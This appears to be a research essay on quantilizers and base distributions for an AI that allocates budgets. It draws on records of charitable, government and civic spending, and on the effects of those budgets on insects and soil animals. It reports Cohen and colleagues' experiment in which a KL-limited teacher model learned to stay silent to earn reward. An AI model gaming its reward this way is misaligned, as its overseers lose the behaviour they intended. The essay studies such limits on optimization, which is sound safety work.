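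For outcomes that affect people, Open Philanthropy described a method close to the kind of score an AI might use. It measures everything against the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On this scale, an extra 1% of income is worth the same to anyone, and a year of healthy life is worth $100,000. A grant should do roughly 1,000 times as much good per dollar as this benchmark, so a health project passes if it saves a year of healthy life for about $100. The foundation chose not to put farmed animals on this scale. It practises worldview diversification, which means setting aside money for several moral outlooks without ranking all the results together. The share that animals receive therefore reflects a decision about how to divide money between outlooks, rather than a calculation based on the number of animals and their welfare ranges.

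Some grants in the database are entirely for small animals. A commenter on Eevee's post found two from Open Philanthropy to the Shrimp Welfare Project, $300,000 in 2022 and $2 million in 2023. Over the same two years EA Funds, which pools money from many donors, gave that charity about $400,000. If each grant counts as one allocation, both Open Philanthropy grants are budgets spent entirely on shrimp. If the database held 2,000 grants, these two would make p equal to 0.1%, and the chance of picking one at q = 0.01 would be 10%. Any insect grants would raise that chance.

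If one allocation is everything the foundation gave in a year, p is zero, because the foundation has never given small animals more than half of a year's money. Both figures come from the same decisions. The right unit depends on the agent's task. An agent that divides a whole endowment among causes should learn from whole years, since no grant officer who approved money for shrimp was proposing to give them all of the foundation's money. An agent that looks for a single project to fund could reasonably learn from single grants.

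The farmed-animal field also depends on very few funders. Sigle (2025), in *Farmed Animal Funders*, writes that a network of more than 50 philanthropists and foundations directs about 75% of the movement's money. Applied to Stray Dog Institute's total, that share is roughly $195 million, which leaves about $65 million from everyone else in the world. On the receiving side, 8% of the organisations in that survey account for 63% of the spending.

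If the agent draws allocations in proportion to their size, these few dozen funders matter far more than millions of ordinary donors do. If a single funder switched $200 million a year from farmed animals to insects, spending on invertebrates would rise to eleven times our generous guess. The field is also growing, so older records are a poor guide to newer ones. Farmed Animal Funders found about $200 million of spending in an earlier survey, and Stray Dog Institute's later total is about 30% higher.

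### Government budgets and official aid

Governments spend far more than charities do. Finance ministries draft the budgets and legislatures vote on them, so one allocation is a country's spending for a year. Countries report this spending to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, under ten functions such as defence and social protection. The OECD has 38 members and a few decades of accounts, so the record holds around a thousand allocations.

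None of the ten functions is animal welfare. Help for wild insects would mostly fall under environmental protection, which gets less than 2% of government spending in the European Union and also covers waste and sewage. Pest control comes under agriculture. Nobody appears to publish the share for invertebrates, but we don't need it to find p. No government has ever spent more than half its budget on insects, so p is zero however we define spending on insects, even if we count the screwworm plant.

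An agent that learned from whole national budgets would not choose a small-animal budget at any q, and neither would a maximizer limited to the same record. Whole budgets also include many items, such as pensions and interest on debt, that have little to do with a charitable sum. A designer might prefer to use single programmes, but then the screwworm plant becomes an allocation spent entirely on insects, and p depends on whether insect control counts as small-animal spending.

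Official aid has the same two levels. The OECD's aid database gives each project a purpose code. There are codes for malaria control, for plant protection and pest control, and for biodiversity, but none for animal welfare. If one allocation is a donor country's aid for a year, p is zero. If it is one project, p is probably close to zero when only insect welfare counts, somewhat higher when biodiversity projects that favour invertebrates also count, and higher again when malaria and locust control are included. Nobody seems to have sorted the projects this way.

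### Votes on city projects

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones their city should fund. Pabulib, an online library of these votes, holds 1,987 files with 37,522 projects and 8,483,967 vote records, or about 19 projects and 4,300 votes per file. Much of the data comes from Poland, because Polish law requires every major city to spend at least 0.5% of its budget through participatory budgeting.

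Pabulib's participatory budgeting data are the only large record in which ordinary people choose among public projects with known costs. We could count either a resident's ballot, with each project's cost attached, or the list of winning projects as one allocation. The list of winners sometimes shows very little about priorities, because in 35 of the 201 files that Pabulib added in its latest large update, the city could afford every project and didn't have to choose among them.

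The same ballots can also produce a different record of winners if the city counts them differently. Pabulib now lets users compare the official winners with those under the Method of Equal Shares, a rule that gives each voter an equal part of the budget to put towards projects they support. Suppose 2% of voters want only an insect hotel, a box of hollow stems in which solitary bees can nest. They may get nothing if the city funds the projects with the most votes, but under equal shares they control 2% of the budget, which may be enough to pay for the hotel.

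No published count appears to exist of how many projects benefit animals, let alone insects. If one project in 200 were an insect hotel or a flower meadow, and these cost as much as the average project, insects would get about 0.5% of the money and p would be below 1%. This illustrative share is probably too high, since such projects tend to be cheap. On the strictest definition the share would be close to zero, because residents often want flower meadows for the view. Counting money spent on insects would also include mosquito spraying. City ballots contain only local projects, so residents can't use them to fund research on springtails.

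### Experiments with a sum to divide

Experiments could fill this gap, because the researcher chooses the options and sees how each participant divides the money. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, describe one they ran with colleagues. Participants divided $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. When the researchers gave no other information, 37% of participants gave everything to the effective charity and 63% split the money. The researchers told another group that, by expert estimates, the best charities do 100 times as much good as the average one. In that group, 56% gave everything to the effective charity and 44% still split the money.

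That experiment didn't compare humans with animals. Other work in the book does, but through choices about whom to save, and no large published set of results seems to record how people would divide money between humans and insects. An upper limit on p would mean little anyway, because p depends heavily on the design of the experiment. One sentence of information changed the choices of 19% of participants in the charity study. The number of charities offered matters too. If a researcher offers one human charity and one insect charity, and 4% of participants answer at random, half of those will give the insects more than half the money. Random answers alone would then make p equal to 2%, twenty times the figure in the invented record.

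### Why the shares are so small

The case for small animals rests on their numbers, but numbers have little effect on how much people give, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked people how much they would pay to clean up polluted lakes in Ontario. Two groups were each asked about the lakes in one region, and a third was asked about those in the whole province. The third group offered only slightly more, although the province is much larger than either region.

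Donations after two disasters in 2010 suggest that the same thing happens with real money. Schubert and Caviola report that the disaster in Haiti affected three million people and drew $3.1 billion in donations, while the one in Pakistan affected 20 million and drew $2.1 billion. That is about $1,030 per person affected in Haiti and $105 in Pakistan. Other differences between the disasters could explain part of the gap. But if nearly seven times as many victims don't bring in more money, we shouldn't expect donors to respond to there being over a billion soil arthropods for every human.

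Scope neglect is weaker when people see the options side by side. In the lakes study each group saw only one option, and most donors also consider charities one at a time. When Stephan Dickert and colleagues asked people directly whether aid should rise in proportion to the number of victims, a large majority said it should. This is some reason to expect more money for small animals in records of decisions where somebody compared options, such as foundation grants, than in records of household giving. The shrimp grants fit that pattern, though two grants are not much evidence.

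People also prefer their own species, and this preference seems to be more than a failure to think about numbers. Schubert, Caviola and colleagues gave participants dilemmas in which they could save either humans or animals. Most saved the humans, even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or greater mental capacities. In other dilemmas involving a single animal species, participants favoured the more mentally advanced animals. Both preferences work against insects, which aren't human and which most people think have very simple minds.

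People's preference for humans over animals grew stronger when Caviola and Valerio Capraro prompted them to rely less on emotion and more on deliberation, although they became more even-handed between dogs and pigs. Upbringing may contribute to the preference, because children aged six to nine are much less inclined than adults to put humans first. Whether an AI should copy this preference is a separate moral question.

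A more familiar explanation is that people give to victims they can picture, but it deserves less weight than scope neglect because several attempts to reproduce this "identifiable victim effect" in experiments have failed. When a girl known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, strangers sent more than $700,000, over four times what the Arthropoda Foundation granted for its seven studies. Nobody can tell a similar story about a particular mite. Feelings do matter in some way, since 78% of British donors in the CAF survey gave an emotional reason for donating, most often that they cared about the cause. Distance may matter too. In Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), which draws on more than 60,000 people in 105 countries, 56% were likely to support charities that work locally and only 22% those that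 work across many countries.

### The records compared

The figures for American giving are based on an assumed $20 million a year for invertebrate welfare, and those for grants on an assumed database of 2,000 entries. The "wider definition" also includes conservation and pollinator schemes, but not insect control. Each ceiling on p is twice the ceiling on the mean share and applies when the agent draws allocations in proportion to their size.

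| Record | One allocation | Mean share for animals | p, individual welfare only | p, wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US giving, 2025 | A donor's gifts in a year | Below 4.0% | Below 0.0065% | Below 8% |
| UK giving, 2025 | A respondent's gifts in a year | At most 9.2% | No estimate; below 18.4% | No estimate |
| Coefficient Giving | One grant | Not estimated | About 0.1% from two shrimp grants | At least 0.1% |
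| Coefficient Giving | A year of grants | Not estimated | 0 | 0 |
| National budgets | A country's spending in a year | Below 2% in the EU, if all of it counts as environmental protection | 0 | 0 |
| Official aid | A donor country's aid in a year | No figure | 0 | 0 |
| Official aid | One project | No figure | Probably near 0 | Above 0, not counted |
| City votes (Pabulib) | A ballot or a list of winners | No figure | Probably near 0 | Below 1% if one project in 200 is for insects |
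| Experiments | One participant's division of a sum | Depends on the menu | Depends on the menu | Depends on the menu |

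## How a record of choices becomes a probability distribution

In that comparison, Coefficient Giving has two values of p for the same decisions, depending on whether one grant or a year of grants counts as one allocation. Before an agent can score anything, its designer has to decide what counts as one choice and how likely people are to do things they have never done. The designer also has to choose between copying the record and training a model to predict what people would do.

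### One history, several values of p

In a hypothetical example, ten small countries publish their accounts for ten years, giving 100 national budgets of $1 billion each. In every country, 20 officials each award five $10 million grants a year, so the record holds 10,000 grants. Ten protect wild insects. Three officials in different countries each gave three of their five grants in one year to insect protection, and a fourth official gave one. If the score ranks small-animal budgets first, the chance of picking one is p/q, as before.

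| One draw | Draws in the record | Small-animal budgets | p | Chance at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| A grant | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| An official's grants for a year | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 15% |
| A national budget | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dollar and grant rows have the same p only because all the grants are the same size. If the insect grants were $1 million each, p would fall to about 0.01% in the dollar row but stay at 0.1% in the grant row.

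No national budget gives insects more than 3%, so p is zero in the last row. Dividing zero by q gives zero, so an agent with this base distribution will never spend most of a national budget on insects, however much good that would do. The same rule excludes yayfly farms, and it would also exclude an excellent health budget if no government had ever passed one like it.

Insects may still get something. At q = 0.01 the agent keeps only one of the 100 national budgets. If helping insects dominates the score, that budget will be one of the three that give insects 3%, so they get 3% every time. If the unit is a grant instead, insects get the whole sum one time in ten, or 10% on average.

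p can also be zero because people were never offered the option. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of people divided donations among charities that the researchers had picked to cover a range of causes, and saw three charities at a time. The International Fund for Animal Welfare got 9.5% of the money, but the list included no insect charity. p would therefore be zero in a base distribution built from these choices, whatever the participants thought about insects.

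### Allocations nobody has made yet

A kind of budget may be missing from a record because people would never choose it, or because the record is too short. Statisticians are wary of concluding that people would never choose it when the record may just be too short. Cromwell's rule is the advice not to assign zero probability to anything logically possible. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

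A record with no small-animal budgets still lets us estimate an upper limit on p. The chance that n independent choices include none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit on p with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 10,000 records the limit is 0.03%, which leaves up to a 3% chance of picking a small-animal budget at q = 0.01. To reduce that to 1%, a designer would need 30,000 records with no such budgets, or 300,000 at q = 0.001.

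The limit can be far too high. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of these look more common than they are. If none of a thousand national budgets went mostly to small animals such as insects, the limit would be 0.3%, and the quantilizer's chance of picking such a budget could be as high as 30% at q = 0.01. But hardly anyone believes that one national budget in 330 would be like that. National budgets also aren't independent, since each country's budget closely resembles its previous one. If the OECD's 38 members provide only 38 independent choices, the limit rises to about 8%.

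The rule also assumes that the record would include a small-animal budget if somebody had made one. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report that they had no burglaries. Burglary there is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents would be much weaker evidence. The OECD's aid database has no code for animal welfare, so finding no projects under that heading is not evidence that none exist.

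To sample, an agent needs a specific probability rather than an upper limit. A designer can get one with additive smoothing, which adds a small imaginary count to every possible option before calculating each option's share. The simplest version, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary case of each option. If the two options are small-animal budgets and everything else, a record of 10,000 ordinary budgets gives small-animal budgets a probability of p = 1/10,002, or about 0.01%. At q = 0.01, the chance of picking one is then about 1%.

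The answer depends heavily on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the list contains a million ways to divide the money, and 5% of them are small-animal budgets that nobody has ever made. If the designer adds one imaginary case for each option, the million imaginary cases far outnumber the 10,000 real ones, so p rises to about 5% and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks a small-animal budget. If the designer adds a thousandth of a case for each option, p is 0.45% and the chance is 45%. Both calculations use the same record, so the record can't settle which is right.

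### Predicting people instead of counting them

A designer could instead train a model on the record and use it to predict what people would propose for the decision at hand. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk, asked where the variety in the base distribution would then come from. A very good model of one person would predict a single choice with near certainty. A poorer model might spread its predictions more widely, but the spread would come from the model's faults, and we would learn little about the person from it. The person could add variety by deliberately choosing at random, but Dai wondered how anyone was supposed to do that.

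Suppose a model assigns 99.9% probability to a grant committee funding a malaria programme and 0.1% to everything else, and the score ranks everything else above malaria. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 1% of the probability, which consists of that 0.1% plus 0.9% from malaria. It therefore funds malaria 90% of the time and something else 10% of the time. The committee might never have chosen any of those alternatives, in which case the 0.1% was the model's error and the quantilizer has made that error a hundred times as likely.

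Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he didn't have a great answer, but he suggested varying the starting conditions. There are many plans a person could have followed but didn't, often because they never thought of them rather than because they judged them bad. A designer could ask what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if a random word had just crossed their mind. Shah accepted that this can spoil some decisions, such as whether to wear a jacket when the simulation has changed the temperature, but he thought it would work well enough in most cases.

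For the grant committee, a designer could shuffle the applications, change who speaks first, or change what the members read that morning. Shuffling seems harmless, because the order has nothing to do with the merits, but it may never produce a vote for insects. The reading could matter much more, and by choosing it the designer would in effect set p. Suppose the committee never funds an insect programme unless its members have just read about pain in insects, and then does so one time in ten. If 1% of the simulated mornings include that reading, p is 0.1%. If 10% do, p is 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks the insect programme every time.

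Taylor also noticed that an imitator may lack the skills of the people it imitates. In her example, a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't do it the way the human does. If it trains itself to fill in the grid as the human would, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer that uses those attempts as its base distribution will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless q is very small.

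The same thing could happen with budgets. Suppose one official in 20 designs an excellent vaccination budget, but an imitator that can't phone clinics or inspect warehouses does so only one time in 10,000. Both propose giving everything to insects one time in 10,000, because that takes no skill. If the insect budgets score highest and the excellent vaccination budgets come second, a quantilizer that draws on the officials at q = 0.01 picks insects 1% of the time and excellent vaccination budgets 99% of the time. If it draws on the imitator, it picks each 1% of the time and a mediocre budget the other 98%. Lowering q to 0.0002 eliminates the mediocre budgets but raises the chance of spending everything on insects to 50%.

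### Language models as stand-ins for donors

Language models are the most readily available imitators of people. A designer could ask one 10,000 times how to divide a sum of money among causes and use the answers as the base distribution. No published experiment seems to have done this with insects as one of the causes, but two recent experiments suggest what might happen.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among two, four or five people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in the race or gender that the name suggested, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, it split the money equally in only 2% of the race comparisons and 28% of the gender comparisons. The models may have recognised the simpler prompts as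 tests of bias, or learned from similar tests in training. Lukk also points out that an equal split may be right when the requests don't differ in any way that matters.

If a model always split money equally between causes too, p would depend only on which charities it was offered. With one insect charity and three others, it would give insects 25% and p would be zero. With three insect charities and one other, it would give insects 75% and p would be 100%. We don't know that models would treat species this way. They split equally in only about 3% of cases when the requests differed in how the person had come to need money, even though the comparison was just as obvious. Lukk had no human baseline either, so we don't know how closely these divisions match what people would do with the same requests.

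Researchers know more about how models weigh species. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people. In one set, two boats are sinking and there is time to save only one. The models nearly always saved one human over several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them, and favoured humans more strongly than either adults or children did. But on a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, they showed less prejudice than people, scoring between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale, while people averaged about 3.6.

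One possible explanation, which the researchers offer tentatively, is that the models' answers depend more on mental capacity than on species. In a third set of questions, the models' answers favoured neither a human nor a chimpanzee when the two had equal mental capacities, while people still favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, five of the seven models favoured it. Giving more weight to mental capacity would count against insects, whose capacities most people rate very low. A base distribution drawn from these models might then have a lower p than one drawn from people, and for a different reason.

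In a separate test, Jotautaitė and colleagues had models judge about a thousand statements that treated animals as less important than humans. Most of the answers were very confident and varied little between runs. This is the problem Dai described, in which one answer has most of the probability. It also makes rare answers hard to measure. The researchers put each dilemma to each model 50 times, and even if all 50 answers saved the human, the model's true rate of saving the animals could be as high as 6% by the rule of three. If it were 6%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could save the animals every time.

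Language models are also trained on a lot of fiction and speculation. A yayfly farm has zero probability in a record of grants, but a model trained on novels and philosophy posts about yayflies will give it a small probability.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to earn a reward while penalising it for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is than under the base model. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes everything it keeps 100 times likelier, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

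An agent that maximizes its average score within a KL limit of 4.6 nats can behave very differently from the quantilizer. Suppose the ten small-animal budgets in the record of 10,000 score enormously higher than the rest. The quantilizer picks one of them 10% of the time, while the agent with the KL limit picks one about 75% of the time. That agent can make those ten budgets 750 times likelier because the limit applies only to the average, so it can offset the increase by making everything else about four times less likely. Taylor has described a family of distance measures, the Rényi divergences, that covers both approaches. KL is one member. The measure at the far end of the family depends only on the largest increase in any option's probability, and limiting it leads to the quantilizer.

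*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a method for language models that is closer to quantilizing. At each step, the method removes every possible next token (a word or part of a word) whose estimated safety falls below a threshold, and keeps the others in their original proportions. Because it fixes the threshold rather than the fraction of probability kept, it doesn't limit how much likelier the remaining tokens become. If they had a combined probability of one in 10,000, each becomes 10,000 times likelier.

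All of these methods measure distance from the imitator, which may itself be wrong about people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that in a situation nobody has faced before, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. Simple behaviour is especially hard to rule out, and an optimizer can choose the simple behaviour that earns the most reward. They prove that for an idealised imitator, once something unprecedented has happened, the optimizer can get nearly maximal reward without moving far from the imitator. How far it has to move depends mainly on how complicated the goal and the new event are to describe, and doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen.

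If someone invented a cheap way to improve the lives of soil mites, "spend everything on the mites" would be a simple plan in a situation no official had ever faced. Even an imitator trained on every budget in history would have to give that plan some probability. The probability might be too small to notice by comparing the imitator's proposals with real ones, but a quantilizer with a low enough q would still choose the plan.

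Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral, a language model, as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher with a reward for student replies that sounded positive, and limited how far it could move from the original model over the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing, which led the student to write nothing too. With a limit of 10 nats, this happened only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the original model above the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

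A distance of ten nats corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model that imitated them. Longer conversations didn't help, because switching to silence used most of the teacher's allowed distance and staying silent used little more. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons other than earning a high reward, and the proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run.

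Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several models of human behaviour that fit the evidence and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. Suppose three such models of the grant committee give health programmes 60%, 50% and 55%, schools 39.9%, 49.98% and 45%, and insects 0.1%, 0.02% and zero. The pessimistic imitator gives health 50%, schools 39.9% and insects zero, and asks the committee to decide in the remaining 10.1% of cases. If one of its models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than people to choose an action. But it would also rule out insects if the committee really did fund them one time in 1,000 and just one model gave them zero. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A handful of ordinary models could be combined instead, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

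*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) starts from a similar idea. Its method combines several models, assumes that only some of them are safe, and can decline to answer. For budgets, this would help most if the models made different mistakes. If they all learned from much the same text, they might give a yayfly farm the same small probability.

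## How side effects on small animals can decide the ranking of ordinary budgets

Suppose a designer removes every yayfly farm and insect charity from the base distribution, so that p is zero for each of them. The agent still has to rank roads, farm subsidies, food aid and clinics, all of which change how people use land. A road covers soil. A beef subsidy can turn forest into pasture. A child saved by a clinic may eat for another sixty years, and growing that food takes land. Forest, pasture and cropland hold different numbers of insects, mites and worms, so nearly every budget has side effects on small animals, and an impartial score includes them.

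The p/q limit doesn't help here, because almost every budget in the record has side effects, not just a rare few. If the side effects are large enough, they determine how all the ordinary budgets rank, including which ones make the top 1%.

### How many insects a person prevents

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in nature, made some of the earlier estimates. In *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2016) started from a study that found invertebrate populations had fallen by 45% in 40 years. He suspected that this overstated the decline, because such studies may miss species that replace the ones they track, so he assumed a fall of only 10%. With about 10^18 insects on the planet, people would then prevent 10^17 insect-years of life each year, or about 14 million for each of seven billion people.

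Tomasik checked the 10% against the loss of forests, which have shrunk from 46% of the world's land before industrialisation to 31%. If forest holds one and a half times as many insects per hectare as other land, this loss alone would have cut insect numbers by 6%. But he is cautious about whether people have reduced the total. Some of the best-known evidence comes from traps that catch only flying insects, and mites and springtails don't fly.

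He also compared the insects with farmed animals. If each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, the suffering of the world's poultry equals that of about 10^15 wild insects, a hundredth of the number people prevent. If each counts in proportion to its body mass, the suffering of cattle alone equals that of 7 × 10^16 insects, almost as many as people prevent.

For an agent with a budget, the useful figure is the effect per dollar. Tomasik's *Cost-Effectiveness Comparison for Different Ways to Reduce Insect Suffering* (2016) estimates that a dollar spent on Brazilian beef prevents about a million insect-years of suffering, but warns that such numbers could be wrong by a few orders of magnitude. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025) says, with fewer caveats, that every other present issue is a rounding error next to the suffering of wild animals. The effects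 of hospitals and schools on people might well be just as negligible in an impartial score.

### Grilo's ranking of ordinary programmes

Vasco Grilo (2025) gives the most detailed comparison of programmes in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?* He estimated how much farmland each dollar adds, then multiplied this by the difference in the number of soil animals between farmland and the land it replaces, and by the welfare of an average animal. The animals are ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes.

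He used the arthropod densities that Rosenberg and colleagues collected and assumed 48.9 nematodes for every arthropod. He used a guess from Gemini 2.5, a language model, for the mix of land that farms would replace. On these figures, a square metre of that land holds about 4.9 million soil animals before conversion to farmland and roughly one million after.

To get from numbers to welfare, he assumed that

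welfare range = (the animal's neurons ÷ a human's neurons)^exponent.

An exponent of 0 gives every animal the same welfare range as a human, and an exponent of 1 makes welfare ranges proportional to neuron counts. An exponent of 0.188 comes closest to the estimates in Fischer's book, while Grilo prefers 0.5. For a nematode with 300 neurons, the welfare range as a fraction of a human's is about 1 in 40 if the exponent is 0.188, 1 in 17,000 if it is 0.5, and 1 in 290 million if it is 1.

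Finally, Grilo assumed that the average soil animal has a bad life, with welfare at −25% of that of a fully happy animal of its kind, so fewer soil animals means more total welfare. At his preferred exponent, turning one square metre of wild land into farmland for a year adds as much welfare as 50 years of healthy human life. If one health budget saves 1,000 more years of healthy life than another, the second can make up the difference by causing an extra 20 square metres of wild land to be farmed for a year.

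The table gives Grilo's results at an exponent of 0.5, in years of healthy human life per dollar. GiveWell evaluates charities and recommends ones that save lives cheaply. The health-policy fund, run by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, pays for work such as campaigns to cut consumption of salt and sugary drinks. Broilers are chickens raised for meat. We added the last column, which follows from Grilo's numbers if we change the average welfare from −25% to +25%.

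| Programme | Intended beneficiaries only | With soil animals, if their lives are bad | With soil animals, if their lives are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-policy fund | 0.148 | 70,600 | −70,600 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 0.0123 | 7,500 | −7,500 |
| Broiler welfare campaigns | 0.255 | 4,600 | −4,600 |
| Buying beef | 0.00008 | 2,630 | −2,630 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 0.701 | 804 | −802 |
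| Less painful slaughter for shrimp | 20.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

If only the intended beneficiaries count, the cage-free campaigns do 57 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. If soil animals count and have bad lives, GiveWell's charities do nine times as much good as the campaigns. If soil animals have good lives, the order reverses and the health-policy fund comes last. The shrimp programme moves from bottom to top even though its own estimated effect stays the same, because Grilo assumes that it uses no extra land.

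The side effects are larger than the intended effects over a wide range of exponents. For GiveWell's charities, they are 263 million times as large at an exponent of 0.19, 610,000 times at 0.5, and 41.5 times at 1. For cage-free campaigns, the ratio falls to 1.48 at an exponent of 1, so a slightly higher exponent would make the intended effects on hens larger than the side effects.

Grilo found that, with the shrimp programme left out, the amount of farmland a programme adds explains over 90% of the variation in its total effect (on a logarithmic scale), for exponents up to 1.12. But the comparison covers only five programmes, and the fit is close partly because Gemini's guesses at the mix of land were nearly the same for all of them. Real projects would vary more. A clinic whose patients buy food from old farmland has a very different effect on soil animals from one whose patients live at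 the edge of a rainforest, and an agent with good maps would rank them accordingly.

### Three uncertain signs

The ranking depends on whether a budget adds farmland, whether farmland has fewer small animals than the land it replaces, and whether those animals' lives are bad. A mistake about any one of these reverses the estimated effect, and a mistake about a second cancels the first.

Campaigns for better chicken welfare show how hard even the first can be. Slower-growing chickens eat more feed for each kilogram of meat, which increases the need for cropland, but the reforms also make chicken and eggs more expensive, so people buy less, which reduces it. When Grilo's *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites* (2026) takes prices into account, cropland shrinks overall. For broilers, the decrease is about a tenth the size of the increase he calculated before including prices,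 and for hens it is about four fifths.

The second question came up after Grilo published his 2025 ranking. Nematodes account for about 93% of the effect at his preferred exponent. He had assumed that fields hold fewer of them than wild land does, but then found surveys that left this unclear, and one that concluded managed land holds more. He decided that it no longer made sense to recommend global health programmes unless they reduced the uncertainty about soil animals. *Crop Cultivation and Wild Animals*, on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, gives reasons why growing crops might increase invertebrate suffering and why it might reduce it. Crops cover 11% of the world's land, so the answer matters for many ordinary budgets.

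People have argued longest about whether small animals' lives are good or bad. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, because most animals die young, often by starving or being eaten. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, accepts this and concludes that losing habitat usually improves animal welfare in the long run, even though burning a forest causes terrible suffering at the time. He allows for exceptions, such as irrigating a desert for cattle, which makes more plants grow and so feeds more insects.

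The argument has weak points. Ng's mathematical model contained an error, and the corrected version leaves open whether there is more suffering or enjoyment. A larva that dies an hour after hatching may also suffer for only a few minutes, and it may not yet be able to feel much. The survivors could have weeks of mild contentment, and nobody knows how many hours of feeding in peace make up for a few minutes of being eaten alive.

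Ng did not want people to destroy habitats and advised extreme caution about disturbing the biosphere, partly because he hoped that people would eventually learn to improve wild animals' lives. Tomasik doubts that anyone could do this for insects without godlike technology. He also appeals to a common intuition that it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to fail to create a happy one. Anyone who holds that view would be glad of fewer small animals if their lives are bad and indifferent if they are good, so the ranking in the table wouldn't reverse. A score that adds up total welfare could reverse it, because it would count having fewer good lives as a loss.

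By 2026 Grilo had almost no idea whether soil animals of any species have good or bad lives. He also allowed exponents from 0 to 2, which made a chicken's welfare range anything from equal to an ant's to six million times as large. At the upper extreme, the chickens matter far more than the ants.

Even with this much doubt, the side effects cancel out of an expected-welfare score only if the agent's doubts balance almost perfectly. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of each of the three signs, and that its errors are independent and only reverse an effect without changing its size. It is then 53.2% sure of the overall direction, and the expected side effect is 6.4% of its full size. For GiveWell's charities at an exponent of 0.5, the expected side effects are still about 39,000 times as large as the benefit to people (6.4% of 610,000).

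Grilo defends this way of counting with an example of two programmes. The first is certain to help chickens by one unit and equally likely to help or harm soil animals by 1,000 units. The second is equally likely to harm soil animals by 1,000 units or help them by 2,000. Grilo prefers the second because its expected gain is 500 units, compared with 1 for the first.

### What this does to the people in the budget

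No published work seems to calculate how such side effects would change a quantilizer's choices, so we work through a simple model. Let each budget's score be H + B, where H is its effect on people and B is its side effect on small animals. Suppose that across the base distribution H and B are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. We measure everything in standard deviations of H and assume that B has a standard deviation of 100.

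On average, the top 1% of a normal distribution lies 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the score were H alone, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would therefore raise the average effect on people by 2.67. When the score is H + B, the increase in H is

2.67 × (1 + 100ρ) / √(1 + 100² + 200ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between H and B. Everything after the 2.67 is the correlation between H and the total score, so the formula says that people gain from the selection only to the extent that their welfare goes along with the score.

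If H and B are unrelated, ρ is zero and average H rises by 0.03, so people do almost as well as if the agent had picked a budget from the record at random. If ρ is −0.3, meaning budgets that help people tend to be somewhat worse for small animals, average H falls by 0.78. In that case, about four in five of the budgets the agent might choose do less for people than the average budget in the record.

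| Spread of B compared with H | Change in H at ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the score is H alone) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.03 | −0.78 |

At ρ = −0.3, people start to lose once B has more than 3.3 times the spread of H, and a smaller q makes their losses worse. With B at 100 times the spread, average H falls by 0.51 at q = 0.1 and by 0.98 at q = 0.001. The cost bound still limits the expected harm to people.

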